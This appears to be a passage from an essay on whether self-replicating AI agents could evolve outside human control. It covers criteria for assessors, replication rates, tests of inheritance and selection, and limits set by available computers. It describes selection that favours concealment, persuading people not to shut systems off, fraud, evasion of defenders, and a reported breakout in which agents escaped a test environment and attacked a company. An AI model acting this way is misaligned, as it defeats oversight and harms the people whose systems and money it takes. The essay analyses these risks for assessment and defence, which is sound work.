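
| Property | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Copying | The system can start new instances of itself |
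| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist |
| Variation | The system can rewrite, retrain or merge parts of itself |
| Selection | Rewards, tests, user attention, sales or survival favour some variants |
| Access | The system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions' procedures |

Developers of high-impact agents would record which version came from which. They could release an agent only if it met certain conditions, such as being unable to acquire cloud computers by itself and passing shutdown tests they had specified in advance.

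The list would help assessors find systems that might evolve, but most of the conditions are yes-or-no rules, and Rana and Singh don't say how much copying or variation is too much. A system can have all five properties and still die out. If 1,000 copies each lead to an average of 0.9 further copies, about five remain after 50 generations. With an average of 1.1, there would be more than 117,000. Assessors would need to estimate this average, as epidemiologists do for a disease, and count only copies that no person had started.

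Investigators would also have to show inheritance and selection. If descendants kept their ancestors' changes for several generations, that would establish inheritance. If the same change then became common in several separate places, more often than chance would explain, that would suggest selection. The best test would be to save old versions and run them against their descendants under identical conditions, as Lenski's team does with frozen bacteria. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) makes its evolved prompts, transcripts and code public, which investigators studying evolution in the wild could rarely do.

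Investigators would also have to rule out human help, since a hacker who regularly released better versions could produce the same pattern of improvement. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* similarly holds that computers could evolve into humanity's successors only if they replicated entirely without human intervention and kept getting better at it.

An escape from human control does not meet this standard. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cites the recent incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that containment can fail, but it would be evidence of evolution only if the agents had left descendants with inherited differences that affected how well they spread.

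### Would spreading produce better technology?

A variant that leaves 10% more copies than its rivals each week will soon outnumber them, whether its advantage comes from a faster algorithm, better concealment or persuading people not to switch it off. The faster algorithm might be useful elsewhere, but the concealment would mainly help the program itself. In Tierra, selection for spreading mostly produced shorter programs and new ways of exploiting neighbouring ones.

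Usefulness can help a program spread if the environment links the two, as Cicala and colleagues and Richards arranged in their experiments. Outside a laboratory, this might happen if agents had to pay for their own computers by selling something that customers wanted. But agents could also obtain money by fraud or use computers without paying, and selection would favour whichever method produced the most copies. If customers reliably rewarded good work, people would again do much of the selecting.

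For innovation to speed up, selection must also favor lineages that change quickly. Barnett's bacteria evolved a way to produce useful mutations quickly because lineages that changed too slowly died out. Defenders who constantly updated their software could put similar pressure on feral AI. But the bacteria's mutation rate stopped rising once they could change fast enough to survive. AI lineages might likewise become only as inventive as defenders forced them to be, and mainly at evading detection.

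Evolvable AI could, in principle, redesign more of its search procedure than AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine can, because its learning rules and the conditions under which it runs could also evolve. If the systems lacked general intelligence and people no longer selected them, the process would come close to the strong reading, although people would have built the first systems. The PNAS paper suggests that this might be another major transition, but notes that AI still relies on people for maintenance and that human deployment policies limit open-ended evolution. Brooks thinks the trends the paper describes, such as growing complexity and teams of agents acting as a unit, also occur in ordinary evolution and don't yet establish a major transition.

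The number of available computers would soon limit even very fast spreading. If 1,000 copies doubled every day and each needed its own computer, they would fill 10 million computers in about two weeks. Once no free computers remained, a lineage could grow only by displacing others, using each computer more efficiently or obtaining more computers.
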